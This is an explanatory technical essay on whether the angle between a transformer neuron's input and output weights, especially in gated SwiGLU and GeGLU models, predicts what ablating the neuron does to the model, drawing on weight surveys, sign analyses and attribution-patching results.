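# Whether the weight geometry of neurons predicts what ablating them does to a language model

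## What a gated neuron reads and writes, and what it means to ablate one

Language models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo are transformers, which are stacks of layers that take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has two or three weight vectors, learned in training and fixed afterwards, that determine what it responds to and what it contributes.

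Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of neural networks compute, have measured the angle between these vectors and used it to sort neurons into those that strengthen the pattern they respond to and those that weaken it. The measurement needs only the weights, so it can be made without running the model. It takes experiments to find out whether the sorting predicts what a model loses when someone switches the neurons off.

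### The residual stream

For each token, a transformer carries one vector, called the residual stream, from its first layer to its last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself, and every attention block and MLP adds its output to the stream. A component reads the stream by taking dot products with it and writes to it by adding a vector. Because layers change the stream only by adding to it, what one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

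Space in the residual stream is limited. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues guessed from this that some components might clear space in the stream.

A normalisation step rescales the residual stream before the MLP reads it. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, used in Llama, only divides by the root mean square. A learned gain then multiplies each entry, and one can fold that gain into the weights that read the result. The rescaling matters for ablation because doubling the whole stream leaves the neuron's input unchanged but halves the size of its output relative to the stream.

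### Neurons without and with a gate

Let x be the normalised stream at some token. In GPT-2, whose MLP Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write out in full, each neuron adds the vector

σ(w_in · x + b) w_out

to the residual stream. The dot product w_in · x is large when x points along the input weight w_in. The bias b shifts it, the activation function σ bends it, and the resulting number, the neuron's activation, multiplies the output weight w_out. The simplest σ is ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 has GELU, a smoothed relative.

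Many newer models have gated neurons instead. Noam Shazeer tried out several gated designs in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, went on into PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. A SwiGLU neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out.

A gated neuron has two reading weights, the gate weight w_gate and the input weight w_in. It applies a nonlinear function to the gate value, w_gate · x, and multiplies the result by the input value, w_in · x. (Many papers call w_in and w_out the "up" and "down" weights.) The third weight vector adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total constant.

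Swish, also known as SiLU, is t / (1 + e^(−t)). Gemma's variant, GeGLU, uses GELU in place of Swish. GELU is t times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Both functions approach t for large positive t and zero for very negative t. In between, they dip below zero. Swish has a minimum of −0.278 at about t = −1.28, and GELU has a minimum of −0.170 at about t = −0.75.

Because of the dip, a negative gate value reverses the direction of a neuron's output instead of setting it to zero. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers had often treated both functions as if they were ReLU. With an input value of 3 and a gate value of 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the neuron adds 5.28 times w_out. If the gate value is −2 instead, Swish gives −0.24 and the neuron subtracts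 0.72 times w_out, about a seventh as much, whereas a neuron with a ReLU gate would write nothing.

This state is common. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) defines a gate as closed when its value is zero or negative, and reports that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a token in the ten gated models it examines. Negative values can also carry information. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of neurons that separate similar inputs by mapping them to very different negative values.

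The input value can also be negative, whatever the sign of the gate, so each neuron has four sign combinations, two of which add w_out and two of which subtract it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, collects example texts for each combination separately, because a list of only the strongest activations would miss the combinations in which a neuron is weakly active.

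### What a cosine between two weights measures

The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The read-write cosine of a neuron is cos(w_in, w_out). A neuron is called strengthening if this value is positive and weakening if it is negative. When the gate is open and the stream already contains the direction w_in, a strengthening neuron adds more of that direction and a weakening neuron removes some of it.

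Random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by about 0.02, so a read-write cosine of 0.5 is far beyond chance. But the output weight is still far from a copy of the input weight, w_in, because only a quarter of its squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along w_in. The other three quarters lie in directions that w_in does not read.

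The cosine also ignores the lengths of the weight vectors. A neuron's write size, which is how much it adds at a token, is the absolute value of its activation times the length of w_out. Write size can differ greatly between two neurons with the same cosine, and from token to token for a single neuron.

### Ablation, and how to score it

To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation while the model runs and compares the outcome with an unmodified run. The replacement is usually zero or the neuron's average activation over many texts, and the choice affects the result. In a gated neuron, the activation is the input value multiplied by the output of the gate's nonlinear function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this product as a scalar that multiplies a fixed write vector, so ablation changes how much the neuron writes but not the direction.

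The choice of outcome also matters. Suppose a text reads "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", and the next word is "tea". The intact model gives "tea" a probability of 80% and "coffee" 20%. Ablating some neurons changes these to 60% and 40%.

| Outcome | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution (nats) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
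| KL divergence from the intact model (nats) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Top guess correct? | yes | yes |

Loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is, and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far ablation moves the predicted distribution from the original. Neither depends on which token came next. Task accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

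If the next word had been "coffee", the loss would have fallen from 1.61 to 0.92, and the ablation would have looked like an improvement. Entropy and KL divergence would be the same with either word. Over many texts, such rises and falls in loss can cancel out, so a small change in average loss does not mean that the predictions stayed the same.

Accuracy is the least sensitive of these measures because it changes only when the model's top answer does. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons by the magnitude of their weights corrupted the input that attention heads depend on and made the model confidently wrong, and that accuracy figures obscured this damage.

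*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that replacing the activations of 1,000 selected GPT-2 neurons, 2.7% of the total, with their means raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, or perplexity by about 12%. Ablating a single neuron usually changes average loss much less, so researchers tend to ablate neurons in groups or look at narrower outcomes.

Entropy is included among the outcomes because of one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output weight vector is long but has almost no effect on the scores of individual tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at larger and larger values, the entropy of the prediction rose sharply, but the ranking of the true next token hardly moved, so accuracy would have changed very little. The neuron lengthens the residual stream in a direction that the output layer barely uses. The final LayerNorm then divides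 by the greater length, which shrinks the components that the output layer does use. Loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident to begin with.

### Why the weights may not settle the matter

A read-write cosine is a fixed property of one neuron, whereas the effect of ablating that neuron depends on the text, which sets the gate and input values, and on the rest of the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes a similar general point that weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, but the contribution of a neuron's activation to the computation varies with the context.

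The effect of ablating a neuron can depend heavily on which other neurons are present. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons that together support the word "an" before a vowel. The experimenters ablated nearly all other MLP neurons in the six layers, then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six, and measured KL divergence from the intact model over 100 prompts. With all six removed, the divergence was 4.56. Keeping only neuron 11888 of layer 14 reduced it to 0.68. Yet removing that neuron when the other five were in place barely changed the prediction, even though its weights, and so its cosine, were the same in both cases. Similarly, components in later layers can make up for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair.

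What a neuron writes to the residual stream affects the model's output only if something downstream reads it. In an experiment from *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the researchers wrote a new direction into the stream at layer eight and installed a unit at layer ten that read it and promoted an unrelated token. The write alone multiplied the token's promotion by 1.1, the reading unit alone left it unchanged, and the two together multiplied it by 3.5. This experiment added to a model instead of ablating part of it, but it suggests the same caution about ablation. A neuron may strengthen a direction considerably, as its cosine indicates, yet removing it may have little effect if nothing downstream reads that direction.

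The cosine could still predict ablation effects on average if training tends to give weakening neurons one kind of function and strengthening neurons another, even though it cannot determine the effect of ablating any individual neuron.

### Where the question came from

The idea that some neurons delete information began as an aside by Elhage and colleagues. Among the hints that some components clear space in the residual stream, they mentioned that some MLP neurons have very negative cosines between input and output weights, "which may indicate deleting information from the residual stream". They added that the deletion might happen only in some cases. They gave no counts, and their paper mostly analyses small models with no MLPs.

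Gerstner and Schütze cite two different sources for it. In their 2025 paper they credit footnote 7 of *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), but in *GLUScope* they cite the 2021 *Mathematical Framework*. The words they quote are in the 2021 paper, so the *GLUScope* citation is correct.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, none of which has gated neurons. They noticed that these weights are nearly opposite in almost all neurons that activate very frequently, and listed this under "Additional Mysteries", among results they did not fully understand.

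Gerstner and Schütze used the read-write cosine to classify neurons, and extended it to gated neurons by adding the gate weight as a further coordinate. In the 12 models they studied, they called neurons with a cosine above 0.5 "enrichment" neurons and those below −0.5 "depletion" neurons. Based on the layers where each kind was common, they conjectured that enrichment neurons build up representations of concepts in the early-middle layers, and that in the last few layers depletion neurons remove what the next prediction does not need. They did no ablations, and said that ablation experiments would have to test the conjecture. The reference list of *GLUScope* includes a follow-up submission by the same two researchers, *Weakening neurons*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "outsize influence". Supporting that claim requires intervening on a running model.

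## What follows from the weights alone

A neuron adds its activation a times its output weight to the residual stream. To find how far this moves the stream along the neuron's own input weight, one projects the write onto w_in:

change along w_in = a · ‖w_out‖ · cos(w_in, w_out)

Here ‖w_out‖ is the length of the output weight. The read-write cosine gives the share of the write that falls along w_in.

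For example, a neuron might have weight vectors that all have length 1 and a read-write cosine of 0.8. This cosine is high, since Gurnee and colleagues found values in GPT-2 from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. If the input value is 2 and the gate value is 3, Swish turns 3 into 2.86, the activation is 5.72, and the neuron adds 4.57 along w_in. If the gate value is −1 instead, Swish gives −0.27, the activation is −0.54, and the neuron subtracts 0.43 along w_in.

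Because the activation is proportional to the input value, the change is also a fixed fraction of what the normalised stream already contains along w_in. The fraction is

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · w_out)

and the input value has dropped out of it. At any one token, then, the gate value and the two weight vectors settle whether the neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads. In the example the fraction is 2.29 with the gate open, which sounds enormous, but the neuron writes to the raw stream and not to the normalised one. If normalisation divides the stream by 10, the raw stream holds 20 units along w_in, and adding 4.57 raises that by 23%. The closed gate lowers it by 2%.

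A neuron reads the raw stream through w_in with each entry multiplied by the learned gain from the normalisation step. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore take the inner product of this rescaled vector with w_out and call a neuron strengthening if the result is positive. The plain cosine between w_in and w_out can have the opposite sign. For example, if w_in = (1, 1) and w_out = (1, −0.5), the dot product is 0.5, but gains of 1 and 3 change it to −0.5. Gerstner and Schütze leave normalisation parameters out of their description, and note that some models, such as OLMo, have none. Multiplying w_in by the gain before computing the cosine gives it the same sign as Dam and Gopalakrishnan's inner product.

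### Four sign combinations

The table covers the four sign combinations of gate value and input value for read-write cosines of 0.8 and −0.8, again with unit weights.

| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Change along w_in, cosine 0.8 | Change along w_in, cosine −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (open) | 2 | 5.72 | +4.57, strengthens | −4.57, weakens |
| 3 (open) | −2 | −5.72 | −4.57, strengthens | +4.57, weakens |
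| −1 (closed) | 2 | −0.54 | −0.43, weakens | +0.43, strengthens |
| −1 (closed) | −2 | 0.54 | +0.43, weakens | −0.43, strengthens |

When the input value is negative, the stream points away from w_in, and a strengthening neuron with an open gate pushes it further away. This is why −4.57 counts as strengthening in the second row. Closing the gate reverses the action of both kinds of neuron, whatever the sign of the input value.

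Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that behaves this way in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its read-write cosine is −0.85 and its input weight points roughly towards "again", so going by the weights it should remove "again" from the prediction. But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the residual stream contains a little of the "again" direction. The input value is positive and the gate value is slightly negative, so the neuron reinforces "again".

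The weights also give only a rough idea of which rows of the table a neuron's activations will fall in. The activation is positive when the gate value and the input value have the same sign. In the "again" neuron, the cosine between the gate weight and the input weight is −0.72, so if inputs pointed in all directions equally often, the two values would share a sign on only a quarter of tokens. Real inputs are not spread evenly in this way, and Gerstner and Schütze were surprised to find that the neuron often activates positively.

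The reversal is weak compared with the normal action, because Swish dips only slightly below zero but has no upper limit. It also fades as the gate value drops further, faster with GELU than with Swish. At −5, Swish is −0.03 and the neuron writes almost nothing.

Neurons without a gate behave differently. GELU multiplies its input by a probability, so its output always has the same sign as its input. If there is no bias, a GPT-2-style neuron with a positive read-write cosine therefore never writes against what it reads. It can still push back against a *change* in what it reads, wherever the GELU curve slopes downwards. As Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out, that happens only below about −0.75, and the slope never gets steeper than −0.13. In a gated neuron, the response to a small change δ in the normalised stream has two parts:

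change in activation = Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · δ) + Swish′(w_gate · x) (w_gate · δ) (w_in · x)

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. The first part follows the sign table. The second appears when the change also moves the gate value, and its sign depends on the input value. So a read-write cosine of 0.5 in GPT-2 and one of 0.5 in Llama describe the same angle but not the same behaviour.

### When a strengthening neuron weakens on average

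Over many tokens, the frequent small subtractions can outweigh the rare large additions. Suppose the neuron with cosine 0.8 is only ever in two states, with a gate value of 3 or −1 and an input value of 2 in both. If its gate is closed on a share p of tokens, the additions and subtractions balance when

4.57 (1 − p) = 0.43 p

which gives p = 91%. If the gate is closed more often than that, this strengthening neuron on average weakens what it reads.

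The figure depends on the gate values one picks. The table gives the share of closed gates at which the two effects balance.

| Gate value when open | Gate value when closed | Balance with Swish | Balance with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | −1 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 54% | 69% |

A neuron whose gate opens only slightly needs far fewer tokens with the gate closed for its net effect to be weakening what it reads. The cosine and the length of the weights don't affect these figures, because they scale the additions and subtractions equally. The input value also cancels if it is equally large whether the gate is open or closed. If it tends to be larger when the gate is closed, fewer closed-gate tokens are needed.

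Dam and Gopalakrishnan's closed-gate shares of 62% to 83% are averages over whole sets of neurons. The subtractions do add up across a layer, but the shares do not show whether a given neuron strengthens or weakens its input on average. Finding that out requires running the model on real text and recording the neuron's gate and input values, but it does not require an ablation.

### Why one of the signs means nothing

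Multiplying both w_in and w_out by −1 doesn't change the vector the neuron adds at any token. The input value changes sign, and so does the activation, which cancels the sign change in w_out. Training could therefore have ended with either version.

The read-write cosine is the same in both versions. The cosine between w_gate and w_out changes sign, for example from 0.6 to −0.6, and so does the cosine between w_gate and w_in. Neither sign alone is therefore informative about what the neuron does. The product of these two cosines is the same in both versions. If it is positive, the neuron tends to add the direction its gate reads, at least for inputs that favour no direction.

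Gerstner and Schütze accordingly ignore the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out) and use its absolute value. Combined with the read-write cosine, and with a threshold of 0.5 for both, this gives six classes:

| Read-write cosine | Output weight also close to the gate weight (in either direction) | Output weight not close to the gate weight |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
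| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

In the conditional classes, the gate typically responds to something unrelated to what the neuron changes. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate responds to "a verb comes next" and whose input and output weights both represent the word "review". If a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens the "review" component already in the residual stream, whether that component is positive or negative. If the stream weakly indicates that no verb follows, the gate value is slightly negative and the neuron weakens that component.

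Swapping the roles gives a proportional-change neuron, with "review" in the gate and output weights and "a verb comes next" in the input weight. It adds "review" when a verb is likely to come next and subtracts it otherwise. The cosines between its weights don't determine whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the direction its gate reads, because that depends on the sign of the input value.

The three cosines also constrain one another. If the two reading weights are at right angles, the squares of their cosines with w_out cannot add up to more than 1, so a neuron with a read-write cosine of 0.8 can have a cosine of at most 0.6 between its gate weight and w_out.

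One can multiply w_in by any nonzero number and divide w_out by the same number without changing what the neuron does. The sign flip is the case where that number is −1. Only the product of the lengths of w_in and w_out is therefore meaningful, not the length of w_out alone. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours versions in which the two lengths are equal. The gate weight can't be rescaled in this way because its value passes through Swish.

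The argument assumes that the input value comes only from w_in. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each neuron adds a constant 1 to its input value before multiplying it by the gate output, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan describe. Flipping the signs of only w_in and w_out therefore changes the neuron's output. At a token where w_in contributes zero to the input value, the neuron still outputs its Swish-like gate output times w_out, so the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out) is informative there.

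### How large a cosine chance produces

If one vector is fixed and the other points in a random direction, their cosine is the second vector's coordinate along the first, once both are scaled to length 1. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine averages zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

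OLMo-7B has a stream of that size and 352,256 MLP neurons. If their input and output weights were random and independent, the largest read-write cosine would most likely be below 0.08, far short of the 0.5 threshold.

When neurons are sorted by sign alone, one with a cosine of 0.01 counts as strengthening, although random weights would produce a value at least that far from zero more often than not. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's sign split includes such neurons, while the 0.5 threshold leaves them out.

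The 1/√d baseline also assumes that weights are equally likely to point in any direction. If a layer's weights crowd into 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine rises to 0.1. To allow for this, one can pair each neuron's input weight with the output weight of another neuron in the same layer and use the cosines of these mismatched pairs as the baseline. Even against this baseline, a cosine that beats chance shows only that training aligned the two weights, not how much the model would lose without the neuron.

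### What else the neuron writes

If the read-write cosine is 0.8, the write has a component of 0.8 of its length along w_in and another of 0.6 of its length perpendicular to w_in. The cosine does not determine which way the perpendicular component points.

Gerstner and Schütze describe "double checking", in which the gate weight and the input weight are perpendicular but both point partly towards the same concept. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each is at 45 degrees to (1, 1). If the concept is at 45 degrees to w_in, and w_out is at 60 degrees to w_in (a read-write cosine of 0.5), then the angle between w_out and the concept can be anything from 15 to 105 degrees, with cosines from 0.97 to −0.26. A neuron at the threshold of the enrichment class can therefore slightly remove the concept it seems to detect, even with an open gate.

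Other neurons in the layer may also cancel part of a write. *RACE* (2026) compares each neuron's write with the total its module adds at that token. Some writes support that total, some oppose it, and some are at right angles to it. A neuron can have a large activation and still contribute little to the total if most of its write lies in directions that other neurons cancel. The neuron's own three weight vectors don't show this cancellation.

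### From a write to the loss

Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the MLP, at one token. For a small change to the stream, the dot product with ∇L gives the change in loss, including the loss on later tokens that attend to this one. Setting the neuron's activation to zero changes the stream by −a w_out. To first order, then,

change in loss ≈ −a (∇L · w_out)

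If the neuron writes in a direction that lowers the loss, the dot product and the activation have opposite signs, and ablating the neuron raises the loss.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used the same approximation to decide which channels to remove from image networks. They multiplied each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and removed the channels for which the product had the smallest absolute value. For an MLP neuron, that gradient is exactly ∇L · w_out.

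Writing out the lengths makes it clear what the formula requires:

change in loss ≈ −a · ‖w_out‖ · ‖∇L‖ · cos(∇L, w_out)

The cosine in the formula is between the output weight and the gradient. None of the three weight cosines includes the gradient, the rate at which the gate opens, or the lengths of the vectors.

Ablating the neuron with cosine 0.8 and activation 5.72 can raise or lower the loss, depending on the gradient. Suppose the gradient has a component of −0.01 along w_in, so that more of this direction would help the prediction. If its component along the perpendicular part of the write is −0.02, the dot product is 0.8 × (−0.01) + 0.6 × (−0.02) = −0.02, and ablation raises the loss by about 0.11 nats. If the perpendicular component is +0.02 instead, the dot product is +0.004 and ablation lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, although the weights, the activation and the benefit of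 strengthening w_in are all the same.

The read-write cosine would predict the loss if gradients were regularly related to the directions neurons read. For instance, training might place weakening neurons where the stream regularly holds too much of a direction, so that removing some of it lowers the loss. This is plausible, but it would be a fact about trained models, not a consequence of the algebra.

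The formula also implies that if training has fully converged, without weight decay, ablating any neuron at every token has no first-order effect on total training loss, whether the neuron is strengthening or weakening. The gradient of that loss with respect to w_out is the sum of a∇L over all tokens, which is zero at convergence. The first-order effect of the ablation is minus the dot product of this sum with w_out, so it is also zero.

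Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, assumes that training has converged, so it drops the linear term and ranks weights by the quadratic one, as *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains. Molchanov and colleagues kept the linear term but took its absolute value, since effects that average to zero can still be large on individual examples. If those effects are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Researchers usually stop training language models before convergence and ablate neurons on text outside the training data, so the linear term will not vanish exactly. Still, if ablating two classes of neurons changes the average loss by different amounts, the difference may come more from curvature than from the gradient.

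### How far the first-order formula holds

Removing a whole activation is not a small change. Researchers know the weaknesses of the approximation from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another input. Activation patching makes the replacement and measures the effect. Zero ablation is activation patching with zero as the replacement.

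*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with measured effects for connections between model components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimate was about twice the measured effect. *AtP* (2024) traces one kind of missed effect to attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero because a small change hardly shifts that attention, but a large change may redirect it. A gradient estimate could therefore overlook a neuron that matters to a later attention head.

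Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error comes from. If δ is the change in the activation, the error is

½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the activation. One might hope to estimate this term from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which anyone can calculate without the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large in three model families, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Using the curvature of the full network helped: on Llama-3.1-8B, a version that makes the change in five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

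Most of what the first-order formula misses therefore arises downstream of the neuron, so a more detailed description of the neuron's own weights and activation function would not capture it.

### What needs no experiment

Ablating a neuron with activation a changes the residual stream just after its layer by −a w_out. The part of this change along w_in is exactly −a · ‖w_out‖ · cos(w_in, w_out). If a researcher ablates a strengthening neuron at tokens where its gate is open, the stream at that point must therefore contain less of the direction the neuron reads. Observing this decrease is not evidence that the neuron strengthens that direction in the sense the class name suggests, because the same would happen in a network with random weights, for any neuron whose cosine happened to be positive.

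Ablating many neurons at once does not change this. The writes of the ablated neurons add up, and one can calculate their total along any direction from the weights and the recorded activations. Measuring this total can catch mistakes in the code, such as a forgotten gain or a swapped sign, but it does not validate the classes.

The arithmetic also gives part of the effect beyond the layer. The stream reaches the output without the neuron's write, and there the model scores each possible next token by comparing the stream with that token's vector. If we hold the final normalisation fixed and ignore everything in between, we can calculate the direct effect on each score from w_out and the activation. Gerstner and Schütze also compare output weights with token vectors to work out which words a neuron promotes.

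In the full model, later layers read a residual stream that lacks the ablated neuron's write. Attention heads may attend to different positions, and the gates of later neurons may open or close, partly compensating for the missing write. These effects are deterministic, but computing them requires running the rest of the network, and the ablated neuron's read-write cosine does not determine them. It is therefore an empirical question whether strengthening and weakening neurons differ in their effects on later layers and on the model's predictions, and ablation experiments can answer it.

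## What surveys of weights and activations find

Computing the weight cosines of every neuron takes less than a minute per model, and recording gate and input values while the model runs on ordinary text takes a few days. Both methods examine the model without ablating anything, so they can suggest what a class of neurons does but cannot measure what ablating it would do to the model.

### Six classes in 12 models

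Gerstner and Schütze sorted every neuron in 12 gated models into their six classes. The models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The classes use a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so neurons in every class except orthogonal output write within 60 degrees of a direction they read, or of its opposite.

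In Llama-3.2-3B, which the two researchers treat as representative, those five classes contain 25% of all neurons and 50% of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, whose output weight is close to the input weight but not to the gate weight. In late layers, few neurons write to a direction they read, and many of those that do are proportional-change or depletion neurons.

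The proportions differ between models. In OLMo-7B, for which Gerstner and Schütze print the counts, 45% of neurons write to a direction they read.

| Class in OLMo-7B | Neurons | Share | Of these, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | none |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
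| Depletion | 847 | 0.24% | 604 |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.07% | 236 |

A neuron is "atypical" if the angle between its two reading weights does not fit the prototype of its class. In the prototype of enrichment, for example, the two reading weights and the output weight lie roughly on one line. Only 24 of the model's 352,256 neurons come close to this prototype. The other 236 enrichment neurons have reading weights that are far apart and an output weight fairly close to both.

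Across the conditional and unconditional classes combined, neurons above 0.5 outnumber those below −0.5 by about nine to one. An experiment that ablated all the neurons in each range would therefore compare groups of very different sizes.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared their classes with the roles that Gurnee and colleagues had defined from output weights alone. A prediction neuron promotes a small set of tokens, and a partition neuron promotes one set and suppresses another. They report that most depletion neurons have one of these roles, which holds for the typical ones (124 of 243) but not for the atypical ones (175 of 604). Both shares are still far higher than for conditional enrichment neurons, of which about 0.2% are prediction or partition neurons. Depth might explain the difference, since depletion neurons and neurons with these roles both occur mostly in the final layers.

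The survey also found two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B. Like the one in GPT-2 medium, they write to directions that the output layer barely uses. Both are conditional depletion neurons in the last layer. If an experimenter ablated all conditional depletion neurons, these two alone might change the entropy of the predictions, and the change would look like an effect of the whole class.

### How the cosine changes with depth

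In all 12 models, the median read-write cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median peaks in the early-middle layers, where conditional enrichment neurons are most common, and later drops below zero. A separate group of neurons close to the depletion class appears in layers 25 to 27.

Some models depart from this pattern in places. In Yi-6B, 68% of neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, but these neurons make up around 25% of each layer from 11 to 17 (of 32). Weakening neurons can also be common in the middle of a model. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons peak in layer 9 of 16, where they are 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons (17%).

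Dam and Gopalakrishnan independently surveyed models with and without gates. They took each model's median read-write cosine over the layers from one-eighth to five-eighths of the way through and, in the gated models, measured how often gates are closed in those layers.

| Model | Median read-write cosine | Share of closed gates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.403 | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.370 | 82% |
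| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.365 | 79% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.362 | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.321 | 73% |
| Gemma-2B | +0.314 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.309 | 80% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.199 | 68% |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.163 | 62% |
| OLMo-1B | +0.038 | 62% |
| OPT-1.3B | +0.026 | no gate |
| GPT-2 | −0.096 | no gate |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.102 | no gate |
| Pythia-160m | −0.362 | no gate |

The median is positive in all ten gated models. Several of these were not in the 2025 survey, including Phi-3-mini and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. The median is negative in GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons with strongly negative cosines mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2. The order is reversed in the gated models.

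Dam and Gopalakrishnan conclude that early layers in the two kinds of model produce the same kind of weakening, despite their opposite read-write signs. In their account, models without a gate do this mostly through weakening neurons, and gated models mostly through strengthening neurons whose gates are closed. A result about "weakening neurons" in GPT-2 may therefore not carry over to Llama.

The sign can also change during training. Between 33 and 64 billion tokens into the training of OLMo-1B, the median cosine in these layers was −0.301, close to the value for the finished Pythia-160m. By 3 trillion tokens it had risen to +0.038, so some neurons must have switched from weakening to strengthening. TinyLlama's median was already +0.170 at its earliest released checkpoint and rose to +0.362. These are single training runs, and we cannot tell from them whether the neurons that changed sign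 took on a new function.

### Where the threshold falls

Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines and found no cluster around zero, where the orthogonal-output neurons should be. Most neurons in a layer form one large cluster, centred above zero in most layers and below it in the last few. Many of the neurons they class as orthogonal output belong to this cluster and lean towards strengthening or weakening. This is some evidence that the six classes are not naturally distinct, since one might expect gaps between them if they were.

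The median cosines in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's survey are also below 0.5, even in the layers where cosines are highest. In those layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the median is 0.370, so more than half of the neurons miss the enrichment threshold of 0.5. However, 0.370 is about 17 times the standard deviation expected by chance in a stream of 2,048 dimensions. With a threshold of 0.3, more than half of these neurons would count as strengthening. Gerstner and Schütze call 0.5 "relatively permissive" and chose it because they thought it made the classes more informative.

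The neurons they picked to illustrate the classes show how fine the distinctions can be.

| Example from OLMo-7B | Class | Gate–output cosine | Read-write cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "review" neuron | enrichment | 0.5048 | 0.7060 |
| "well" neuron | conditional enrichment | 0.4119 | 0.5982 |
| "again" neuron | depletion | 0.7218 | −0.8542 |
| "these" neuron | conditional depletion | −0.4992 | −0.5775 |
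| "when" neuron | proportional change | 0.5814 | −0.4182 |
| "there" neuron | orthogonal output | −0.4057 | 0.0669 |

The "these" neuron would be classed as a depletion neuron if its gate–output cosine were larger in magnitude by 0.0008, and the "review" neuron would be classed as a conditional enrichment neuron if its cosine were smaller by 0.005. Differences this small would hardly change the effect of an ablation, so an experiment would lose less information by treating the cosine as a continuous quantity than by comparing classes.

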